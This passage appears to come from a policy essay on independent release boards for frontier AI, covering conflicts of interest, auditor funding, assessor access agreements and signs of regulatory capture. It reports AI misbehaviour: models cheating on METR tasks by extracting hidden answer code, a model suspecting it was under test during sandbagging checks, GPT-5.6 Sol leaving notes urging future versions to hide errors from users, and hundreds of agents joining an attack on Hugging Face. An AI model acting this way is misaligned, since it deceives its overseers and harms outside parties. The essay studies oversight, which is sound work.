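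The study counted the financial ties that members reported at meetings between 2000 and 2024. The share with a reported conflict fell from 42.8 per cent to 5.0 per cent over the period, according to BioSpace's *Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades*. The average was 13.5 per cent. CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers very low* explains that the researchers included some ties too minor to count under the committee's rules, so the rate under those rules may have been lower. The figures would not include ties that members did not report. Think Global Health reports that only one of the 17 people Kennedy dismissed had declared potential conflicts. She had run vaccine trials and stayed out of decisions on the vaccines involved.

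Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissal. Recruitment had normally taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups that study the evidence before a vote, calling the organisations special interest groups. The new members voted for several changes, including one, passed 8–3, to leave hepatitis B vaccination at birth to individual choice when the mother tests negative. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the new committee.

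The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that they were likely to win. His order, attached to the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), relies on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced". Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines, and that the government had given no reason for skipping its own selection process. He suspended 13 appointments, the disputed votes and the January schedule. He did not reinstate the people Kennedy had dismissed, and he declined to decide which new members could stay, because choosing a lawful committee was the agency's job.

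The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 appointments. It argued that an appointment harms nobody until the CDC director acts on the committee's advice, so the medical groups could not sue over it. It also warned that judges would have to check the credentials of advisers across the government. More narrowly, it argued that Murphy should have suspended only as many members as necessary to restore the balance. At the hearing on 6 October, the appeal court's chief judge, David Barron, said the order didn't explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

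The appeal was still pending in November, and the committee had not met since the ruling. It had cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for 24–26 February 2027, according to Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*. The health department reopened nominations on 30 October, with a deadline of 31 December. Demasi (2026), in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*, notes that the department did not say whether it would replace every member or only fill some seats.

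Leaving a committee empty delays decisions that depend on its recommendations. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, relaying a Guardian report, gives the example of a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA approved in August for people aged 50 and over. Without a recommendation by the end of 2026, insurers will not have to cover it until at least January 2029. Experts told the Guardian that Kennedy could have appointed new members through the proper procedure at any time.

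The CDC director could reject the old committee's advice and explain why, so the committee had no power to obstruct Kennedy. This weakens the argument his supporters can make for replacing its members, which is that voters chose a president who wanted a different health policy and that advisers whom nobody can replace could obstruct it. Replacing the members let the government present its policy as the advice of an expert committee.

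### Keeping a board alive after a dismissal

The judge could act partly because the government had written down what a balanced vaccine committee looked like. The charter listed the kinds of expertise members needed, and a separate plan described how to recruit them. In December 2025, while the lawsuit was under way, the government dropped the regulation that required committees to have such a plan. A release board needs similar documents, and the person who appoints its members should not be able to rewrite those documents alone.

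The lawsuit protected the vaccine committee from an improper membership but left it unable to work. A release board's charter can reduce this risk by keeping each member in place until a properly appointed successor arrives, and by letting the nominating bodies fill any seat that has been empty for, say, 60 days. Otherwise, an opponent of review could disable the board by leaving seats vacant. An empty board would block every launch if launches needed its approval, or let every launch proceed if release were the default.

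American constitutional law makes it harder to give members of a public board strong protection from dismissal. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a double layer of protection from removal for members of the body that supervises company auditors. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld the appointment of a panel of health advisers partly because the health secretary could remove them at will. A federal release board might therefore have to rely on weaker rules, such as a notice period before any dismissal and written reasons sent to Congress. A company that sets up its own board does not face this obstacle.

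### Do financial ties change votes?

Two studies of the FDA's drug advisory committees appear to disagree about financial ties. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of them, yet only 1 per cent of committee members stepped aside. For the 76 meetings that included a vote on a specific product, Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the voters who had conflicts. The margin became less favourable to the drug in most of these meetings, but the majority never changed sides.

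Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, looked at how each person voted instead. She used 15,739 votes by 1,379 people at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011, and separated members with ties only to the company seeking approval from members who also had ties to its competitors. Her results use odds, meaning the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one:

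- Members with ties only to the applicant had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties.
- Members who served on the applicant's advisory board, and on no competitor's, had 4.97 times the odds.
- Members with ties to both the applicant and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which is not a statistically significant difference.

If a member without ties would vote for the applicant half the time, a member with ties would do so 60 per cent of the time under the first ratio and 83 per cent under the second.

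The two studies are compatible. Lurie and colleagues asked whether conflicted voters changed the result, and a few biased votes rarely do that on a large committee with a clear majority. They also excluded all the conflicted voters as one group when they recounted the votes. If Pham-Kanter is right, that group includes both people who lean towards the applicant and people whose ties give them competing interests.

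A release board would probably be much smaller than an FDA committee, so one biased member would matter more. Suppose that one member votes for release 83 per cent of the time, and that each of the others votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. The chance of a majority for release then rises from 50 per cent to 57 per cent on a panel of 13, and to 67 per cent on a panel of three.

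Neither study proves that money caused the votes, because a company may choose advisers who already like its product. Either way, the company's supporters are overrepresented on the committee.

Pham-Kanter's result for members with several ties gives a release board only limited reassurance. One company's new drug may take sales from another's, so a member's ties to both may partly cancel out. AI developers also compete, but a lenient decision on one model sets a precedent that helps all of them, so an expert who consults for four laboratories might favour none of them and still prefer a low standard.

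### Where reviewers go next

A reviewer with no current ties to an industry may still hope for a job in it. *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. (Prasad later joined the FDA and was in charge during the dispute over Elevidys.) The study did not test whether those 15 had been more lenient as reviewers.

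Committee members who keep their university jobs can also profit later. *Hidden Conflicts?* (2018), Charles Piller's investigation for *Science*, followed 107 doctors who had voted on drug approvals. Forty later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had backed, or from those makers' competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. A disclosure form that covers only the past would miss these payments. Some of the money paid for legitimate research, and drug companies naturally want to work with leading specialists.

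Studies of other agencies disagree about whether the prospect of a job makes officials more lenient. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the SEC, the US financial regulator, who later joined law firms that defend clients against it had been, if anything, tougher in their enforcement. One explanation is that a law firm wants someone who has shown skill in difficult cases, whereas a patent applicant may prefer someone friendly.

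A frontier developer might want to hire a reviewer who found a serious flaw, because she is good at finding them, or one who overlooked it. Since a board can't tell in advance which kind a developer will hire, a waiting period is sensible. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing roles in either direction. Given what Piller found, reviewers leaving a release board should have to wait before accepting consulting work, research grants or advisory board seats from a developer, as well as jobs. The board should also pay full-time reviewers during the waiting period, because otherwise only wealthy people could afford to take the job.

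### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay reviewers comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where certain factories have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

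They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept the ordinary system. For the other group, they changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. These were the back-checks.
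4. In the second year, auditors whose reports had matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

Under the ordinary system, false reports were routine. Auditors reported that about 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character or skill. Pollution at factories in the new system fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audits.

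Because the experiment introduced the changes as a package, nobody can say how much each one contributed. Random assignment might do little without the back-checks, for example, since a factory could still bribe whichever auditor arrived. The factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could penalise them or close them down. Honest reports to an AI review board without any powers might not have the same effect.

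### Copying it with few AI evaluators

Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had many auditors who could take a standard reading. Suppose instead that only six organisations can test a frontier model for a given danger, and four of them have worked for the applicant in the past two years. The applicant can easily anticipate a draw between the other two and be generous to both in advance. The board could widen the draw by selecting individual experts instead of organisations and forming a team for each case. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single auditor has all the necessary skills, and these arrangements would suit such teams.

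When the board signs the contract and pays the evaluator, the developer loses a means of pressure, even if only one organisation can do the work. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million on each review and expects ten more from the same developer. If an adverse report raises the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator an expected $3 million, three times its profit on the current review. The evaluator doesn't face that loss if the board awards the contracts and the developer has no say in them.

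Back-checks may be easier for AI models than for smoke in Gujarat, because smoke changes from hour to hour, while a board can store an exact copy of a model, with its settings, and ask a second team to repeat the tests. If the first team falsified five of its 50 results, a second team repeating ten at random would have a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the false ones. Some AI tests give varying results even on the same copy, so the second team would need to run them enough times to tell a falsified result from chance variation.

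A back-check catches an evaluator who misreports a test, but not one who chose the wrong test. This matters more in AI than in pollution control because AI has no agreed safety test. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same weakness. If a board rewards them only for results that others can reproduce, they may avoid the open-ended searches most likely to find a new danger.

### Who should pay

There are several ways to fund a board, and each gives somebody a way to apply pressure.

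| Funding model | What can the payer do after an unwelcome decision? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company hires and pays its reviewer | Hire someone else next time | The reviewer needs repeat business |
| Fee for each application | Bargain for easier terms when the fee scheme comes up for renewal | The reviewing body depends on a flow of applications |
| Levy on all developers, paid into a common fund | Lobby to cut the levy, or leave if it is voluntary | A few large companies supply most of the money |
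| General taxation | Nothing directly | Politicians can cut the budget |

Payment by the company under review is the easiest model to start, because it needs no new law and the cost falls on those who create the risk, but it failed in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would keep this model for auditors and assessors. It would ban fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor could still lose its next contract over unfavourable findings. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment models, and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

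The FDA's user fees work differently. A drug company owes its fee whichever way the agency decides, and it cannot take its application to a rival regulator in the United States. Any influence comes through the renewal of the fees, which Congress has to reauthorise every five years after the agency and the industry negotiate goals such as review times. Because the fees cover a large part of the cost of reviewing drugs, the FDA can't easily walk away from those talks. An AI board funded by fees would have fewer applicants and depend more on each of them. If one laboratory submitted a third of the models, its decision to skip a launch could force the board to dismiss staff.

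Paying reviewers from a common fund weakens the link between their income and any one case. The body that supervises American company auditors is funded this way. Public companies pay it a compulsory levy, in proportion to their market value, whether or not it has criticised their auditor. The companies still pay their auditors directly. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems or would gain from a larger market for audits, so they have an interest in the proposal.

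A release board's levy should be compulsory, and developers should pay it several years in advance. It could rise with a developer's spending on AI, which would keep it low for small companies. The largest developers would then provide most of the fund, however, and could jointly threaten to challenge the levy. A reserve covering two years' work would let the board survive such a dispute. Funding the board through general taxation would avoid dependence on developers but expose it to political interference, as the vaccine committee's history shows, so a reserve would be useful there too.

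### Shares, compute credits and access

Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and were paid partly in shares. If a reviewer still holds $5 million of a developer's shares, and blocking a release would cut the share price by 2 per cent, voting against release could cost her $100,000. Shares in a rival create the opposite incentive, because blocking the release may help the rival.

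Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. That would tell the board who holds shares, but the board would also need a rule about what follows. A release board should go further than the FRONTIER Act's ban on stakes in the audited developer and cover competitors too:

- Voting members and lead evaluators hold no shares, options or profit rights in any frontier developer, or in a company whose value depends heavily on one. Broad index funds are allowed.
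- The rule also covers spouses and dependent children.
- A new member sells before the first case. If the shares belong to a private company and cannot be sold yet, the member may advise but not vote.

A blind trust would not solve the last problem. A trustee could manage the shares without telling the owner, but the owner would know which shares the trust held until the trustee sold them.

Payments in kind are easier to overlook. A developer may give a research group free computing time or use of its models, which can be worth more to an academic than a consulting fee. A board should value this support at market price and treat it as income. It could also use the common fund to buy computing time for evaluators, so they do not have to ask a developer for it.

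An evaluator can depend on a developer for access even if the developer doesn't pay it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An evaluator that publishes an unfavorable result may get the next model later than its rivals, or not at all. A nonprofit that takes no money from developers is still exposed to this, because its reputation depends on studying the newest systems. If the board decided which evaluators got access and required the developer to provide it to each on the same terms, the developer could no longer quietly punish one of them.

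Moves between government and industry need the same waiting periods as moves between evaluators and industry. For example, an official who helped decide which customers could use GPT-5.6 would be valuable to a company seeking access. The waiting periods should also apply to someone who moves from a laboratory to a government testing centre and then reviews a former colleague's work.

### The cost of strict rules

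The main objection to these rules, and a reasonable one, is that they could exclude the people who know most. Someone who has trained a frontier model will notice weaknesses in a safety test that an academic might miss, and nearly all such people have worked for a developer. Congress faced a similar problem with drug advisers. In 2007 it capped the number of waivers the FDA could give to experts with conflicts of interest, and in 2012 it removed the cap after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill its committees.

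The vaccine committee's record suggests that independence and competence often conflict less than they seem to. Reported ties there fell by almost nine-tenths between 2000 and 2024, while the committee kept recruiting vaccine specialists. But it had decades to make that change and a much larger profession to recruit from than a release board would have. Its history in 2025 shows the risk of pursuing independence without protecting competence. Kennedy replaced the members in the name of removing conflicts, and the judge then found that most of the new committee had little relevant experience.

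A release board can limit the loss by separating advice from voting. An expert with a recent tie could submit written evidence and answer questions in front of the whole panel, then leave before it discusses the decision. This would work only if the voting members knew enough to challenge her, so at least some of them would need practical experience of testing models, gained at universities, security firms or laboratories they had left some years earlier. If the board could not find such people, it could grant a waiver letting someone with a recent tie vote in a single case, and publish the reason. It should never grant one to anyone who holds shares in the applicant or sits on the applicant's advisory board.

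## What reviewers may see and publish

A reviewer with no shares in the company, a fixed term and a salary from a common fund can still reach the wrong decision if the company controls what she sees. A confidentiality clause may also stop her from explaining her decision, even when it is right. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The terms of those agreements are the best public evidence of how much control a leading developer will give up.

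### Steering an honest board

A company can mislead reviewers with accurate figures by choosing which ones to share. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated how long a person would need for software tasks that the model could finish half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. It was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. A board that received only the 11-hour estimate, without transcripts of the runs, could not have known how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

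Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government cyber test in which giving the model ten times as much computing improved its performance by up to 59 per cent. An applicant that wanted a reassuring result could therefore limit the computing. The post also describes how Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose to avoid restrictions. The model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. Reviewers who saw only the answers would have missed this reason for caution.

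Companies can also sway a board by giving it too much information, even if nobody lies or hides anything. Wagner described this in American rule-making as information capture. A party can usually raise a point in court only if somebody raised it with the agency first, and the agency has to answer every significant comment, so companies submit everything. Groups with small budgets drop out, and officials come to depend on the companies that know the material.

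Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts after the Hugging Face incident. One person would need more than six years to read them all at five minutes each. If three of them showed a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 2 per cent chance of including at least one.

A company can also submit a file too close to the deadline for anyone to test it. Even evidence that arrives on time can be in a form nobody can test, like the read-only model that NICE gave Eisai.

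Finally, a company can show reviewers everything and forbid them to publish it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

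### Six days on site

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can achieve with limited access. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit did the work. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI initially gave them two days at the company, then invited them back for a total of six.

METR's August report counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all, the three researchers would each have had to spend every eight-hour day on site reading, and together get through about eight items a minute. They instead relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and acknowledged that these had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three later wrote that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", and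 that good methods for overseeing groups of AI agents did not yet exist.

The team still established a good deal, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Its limits matter most for what it did not find, because a claim that the files contain nothing worse depends on the quality of the search. A message in which an agent plans a break-in is evidence however the researchers found it. A board that uses AI tools to read a company's files should have people check a random sample of the items those tools marked as harmless, and it should not rely only on the applicant's own models for the search.

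### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September, Anthropic committed to giving embedded assessors the same access as employees. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for this level of access later that month. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public launch. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For instance, an outsider cannot check whether the company's monitors cover every internal use by prompting a model.

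OpenAI's detailed principles, published on 22 September, were more cautious. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, lists all seven principles, including a scope agreed in advance and access in proportion to the task, within limits that protect intellectual property. An employee's access is not normally tied to testing a few agreed claims, so OpenAI had qualified Altman's pledge within ten days of his making it.

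Anthropic's pledge as written is still the more generous, but outsiders can judge it only by the contracts that follow. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, as a partnership. This listing confirms that METR and Anthropic cooperated, but not that METR's staff worked inside the company or could question employees freely.

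### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. The table lists the main terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
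| Length | Four months | Unspecified | Unspecified | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems and records | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Internal models and systems | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Interviews | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Unspecified | Unspecified | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
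| Redaction | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | Findings, with no format specified | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving them.

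Apollo Research will embed six people at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

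**Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says it takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. This gives the committee evidence unfiltered by managers, which it needs to challenge them.

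Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about it. This restriction is serious because if Transluce found a danger like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, the directors would learn of it but the public would not. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would also look at how test results affect release decisions, which is closer to what a release board needs to know.

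METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges, in a footnote quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI's September principles had included independent investigation of critical incidents, but none of the four November assessments is described as such an investigation. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope. METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

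Goodfire studies the computations inside AI models. According to IT Pro, its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. The blog thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. The work may well make models safer, but a release board should treat it as advice to the developer unless Goodfire also independently judges the developer's claims.

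### What employees tell an assessor

Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for two weeks during training. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or check the monitor's logs for a gap. If Apollo had no access to the logs and OpenAI refused to confirm, Apollo could publish the refusal but not the engineer's account. Readers might then be unable to tell whether there had been a serious failure or a misunderstanding.

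Some corroboration is sensible, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, but OpenAI influences both ways of corroborating the statement. It decides whether to attest, and it controls access to most of the records that could settle the matter. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story. Employees therefore cannot report a problem discreetly under this arrangement.

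OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other staff less willing to talk to assessors.

### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which can show who knew about a problem and when, even if staff left that out of formal documents. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to thezvi, none of the assessments checks whether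 OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who do not yet have approval. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models most important for testing key safety claims.

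The critics are right that OpenAI did not keep its pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Some critics have interests of their own, since Korbak lost his job at OpenAI and the parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing the company over copyright. But the published terms support their main point. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but not of promising something larger two months earlier.

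The November terms improve on METR's agreement in June, when only an informal understanding stopped OpenAI from blocking conclusions it disliked. OpenAI has now agreed not to redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions.

### What a reader can conclude

An audit can be honest and still support only a modest conclusion. To make the difference visible, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels in their January 2026 paper on frontier auditing. The levels run from an audit of limited length to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. In rough terms, a reader could draw these conclusions:

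- **Level 1:** The company's claims about the systems examined held up during the audit, assuming that it supplied honest and reasonably complete information.
- **Level 2:** The auditors had wider access to the organisation and its records, so the conclusion also covers more of the company's practices. Determined deception could still succeed.
- **Level 3:** The auditors checked the most important information for themselves, so hiding a serious problem would be difficult.
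- **Level 4:** The conclusion should hold even if the company actively tried to deceive the auditors. Governments could rely on this level when checking compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues want the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. OpenAI's pilots appear closest to the first, because they are short, cover selected systems and depend on OpenAI for access. If Apollo finds no sign of subversion, that finding would cover only the models and records it saw, and readers couldn't conclude from it that OpenAI's models are safe.

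A release board should state the assurance level of its evidence in each decision. It could also require a higher level for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

### Minimum terms for a release board

A release board needs stronger rights than the November agreements give, because its decisions affect people who have no contract with the company. A charter or statute should include at least the following:

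1. **Documents.** The board can demand any relevant record, test result or saved version of a model, and the company must answer within five working days. If the company withholds something, it must identify the item and give a reason. A named executive signs a statement that the response is complete.
2. **Interviews.** The board can speak in confidence to any current or former employee. The company does not choose the people, attend the interviews or learn who took part. Employees can speak despite any non-disclosure agreement, and the company may not punish them for it.
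3. **Redactions.** The company may request the removal of specific passages for reasons listed in the charter: trade secrets, personal data, or details that would help an attacker. Embarrassment is not a reason. Someone independent of the company settles disputes within ten days.
4. **Reasons and dissents.** The board publishes its decision, the vote, the reasons and any dissent, including when it approves a release. It also reports what evidence it asked for and did not receive.
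5. **Contacts.** The board and the company log every meeting, call and written exchange about a case, with the date, the participants and the subject. The board publishes the log with its decision.

The right to documents needs a rule against excess volume, because otherwise the company could comply by sending everything. The company should submit a short case for release, perhaps 50 pages, that links each safety claim to its evidence. The full records would remain in a searchable archive, from which reviewers could choose their own samples. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators report which claim they tested, on what system, with what budget, and how they checked for cheating. The board could require the same details for every test.

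Confidential interviews must also be fair to the company. The board should tell the company the substance of any serious allegation, without naming the employee, and give it time to reply. The board should look for corroboration before publishing the allegation, but it should not need the company's permission. It may have to keep some evidence confidential, because disclosing a fact that only one person could have known would identify the source.

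A published dissent shows outsiders where the evidence was weakest. Members might write dissents to attract attention, but a unanimous announcement can conceal a close vote. A contact log would help prevent gaps like those in the FDA's records of its dealings with Biogen over aducanumab. These terms should also bind a government reviewer, unlike the US framework that the White House chose not to publish.

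### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about wider access. A rival could profit from a training method, a spy could steal weights, and a detailed account of how a safeguard failed could help criminals repeat the attack. Each additional person with access could also leak information. METR agrees that companies may reasonably check an outside report for sensitive intellectual property before publication.

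Most of these worries justify limits on how reviewers handle information, not on what they may see. Reviewers can work on the company's premises and devices, as Transluce's staff will, and leave without copies of the weights or source code. They can write a full report for the board and a redacted one for the public. Background checks are reasonable, but the board or a government security agency should run them, because a company with the final say on personnel can reject a difficult reviewer and cite security.

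If an assessor finds a danger such as a working way past a safeguard, the company should have time to fix it before the board publishes the finding. The charter could allow 30 days, with one extension if the board agrees, after which the board would publish at least the nature of the problem. The delay should not apply to telling the board, which may have to stop a launch that is only days away.

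A few records may be too sensitive for any outsider to inspect, or subject to government secrecy rules. The applicant would then have to persuade the board without them. The board should not lower its estimate of how likely serious harm is because of a reassuring test it could not examine. It might therefore wrongly hold a release, and this would hurt a small developer without a secure review room more than a large one. The board could reduce that disadvantage by using its common fund to provide a secure facility, and by considering, before it orders a hold, a limited release that the remaining evidence can support.

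## Checking whether a board has been captured

Outsiders can examine the votes, reasons and contacts a board publishes, but there is no agreed way to judge from them whether it has been captured. Carpenter complained in ProMarket that there are no settled measurements or warning signs for capture. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, call the field's standards of evidence "rather low". Many studies show that an agency's decisions matched what industry wanted, but few rule out other explanations, such as industry and the public wanting the same thing.

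### Approval and reversal rates

Approval rates are easy to count, but they depend on what companies submit. In the invented example of 70 good and 30 bad applications, reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time approve 66. If companies test their models more thoroughly before applying, so that 95 of the 100 applications are good, the same reviewers approve 86.

Reversal rates depend even more on who appeals. If all 34 refused applicants in the example appeal, an equally accurate second-stage board reverses 9 of the refusals, or 26 per cent. If only the 7 wrongly refused applicants appeal, it reverses 90 per cent. A captured board that approves 30 per cent of the bad models instead of 10 per cent would reverse 42 per cent of refusals when everyone appeals, less than half the rate of a sound board that hears only justified appeals.

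Evidence also improves between attempts, and the application may change, as it did in most of the European medicines committee's reversals. When a developer succeeds after fixing a fault, that suggests the refusal worked.

A low reversal rate doesn't prove independence. If a captured first-stage body already gives developers what they want, they have no reason to appeal, so the second-stage board has nothing to reverse. A timid board may also uphold every decision to avoid trouble. A board that knows outsiders are watching its reversal rate can overturn a few unimportant decisions to improve its image. Mehta expects AI companies to treat safety metrics similarly, improving the score without reducing the risk.

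### How a neutral regulator can favour large companies

Suppose outsiders find that a board approves large developers' models faster than small developers' models. Stigler would have inferred capture. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) used a mathematical model to test whether the same pattern could arise when no company has any influence.

His regulator, based loosely on the FDA, wants to protect its reputation for safety but also faces pressure from patients who want new drugs. It does not know how dangerous a drug is. By time *t* it has observed an amount of harm

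*X*(*t*) = *µt* + *σz*(*t*),

where *µ* is the drug's true danger, *z*(*t*) is random noise and *σ* sets the size of the noise. As results arrive, the regulator updates its estimate of *µ*. At each moment it can approve the drug or wait for more data. A later recall would not restore its reputation, so waiting is valuable while it remains unsure. It approves only when the estimated danger falls below a limit, and the limit is stricter when its uncertainty is greater.

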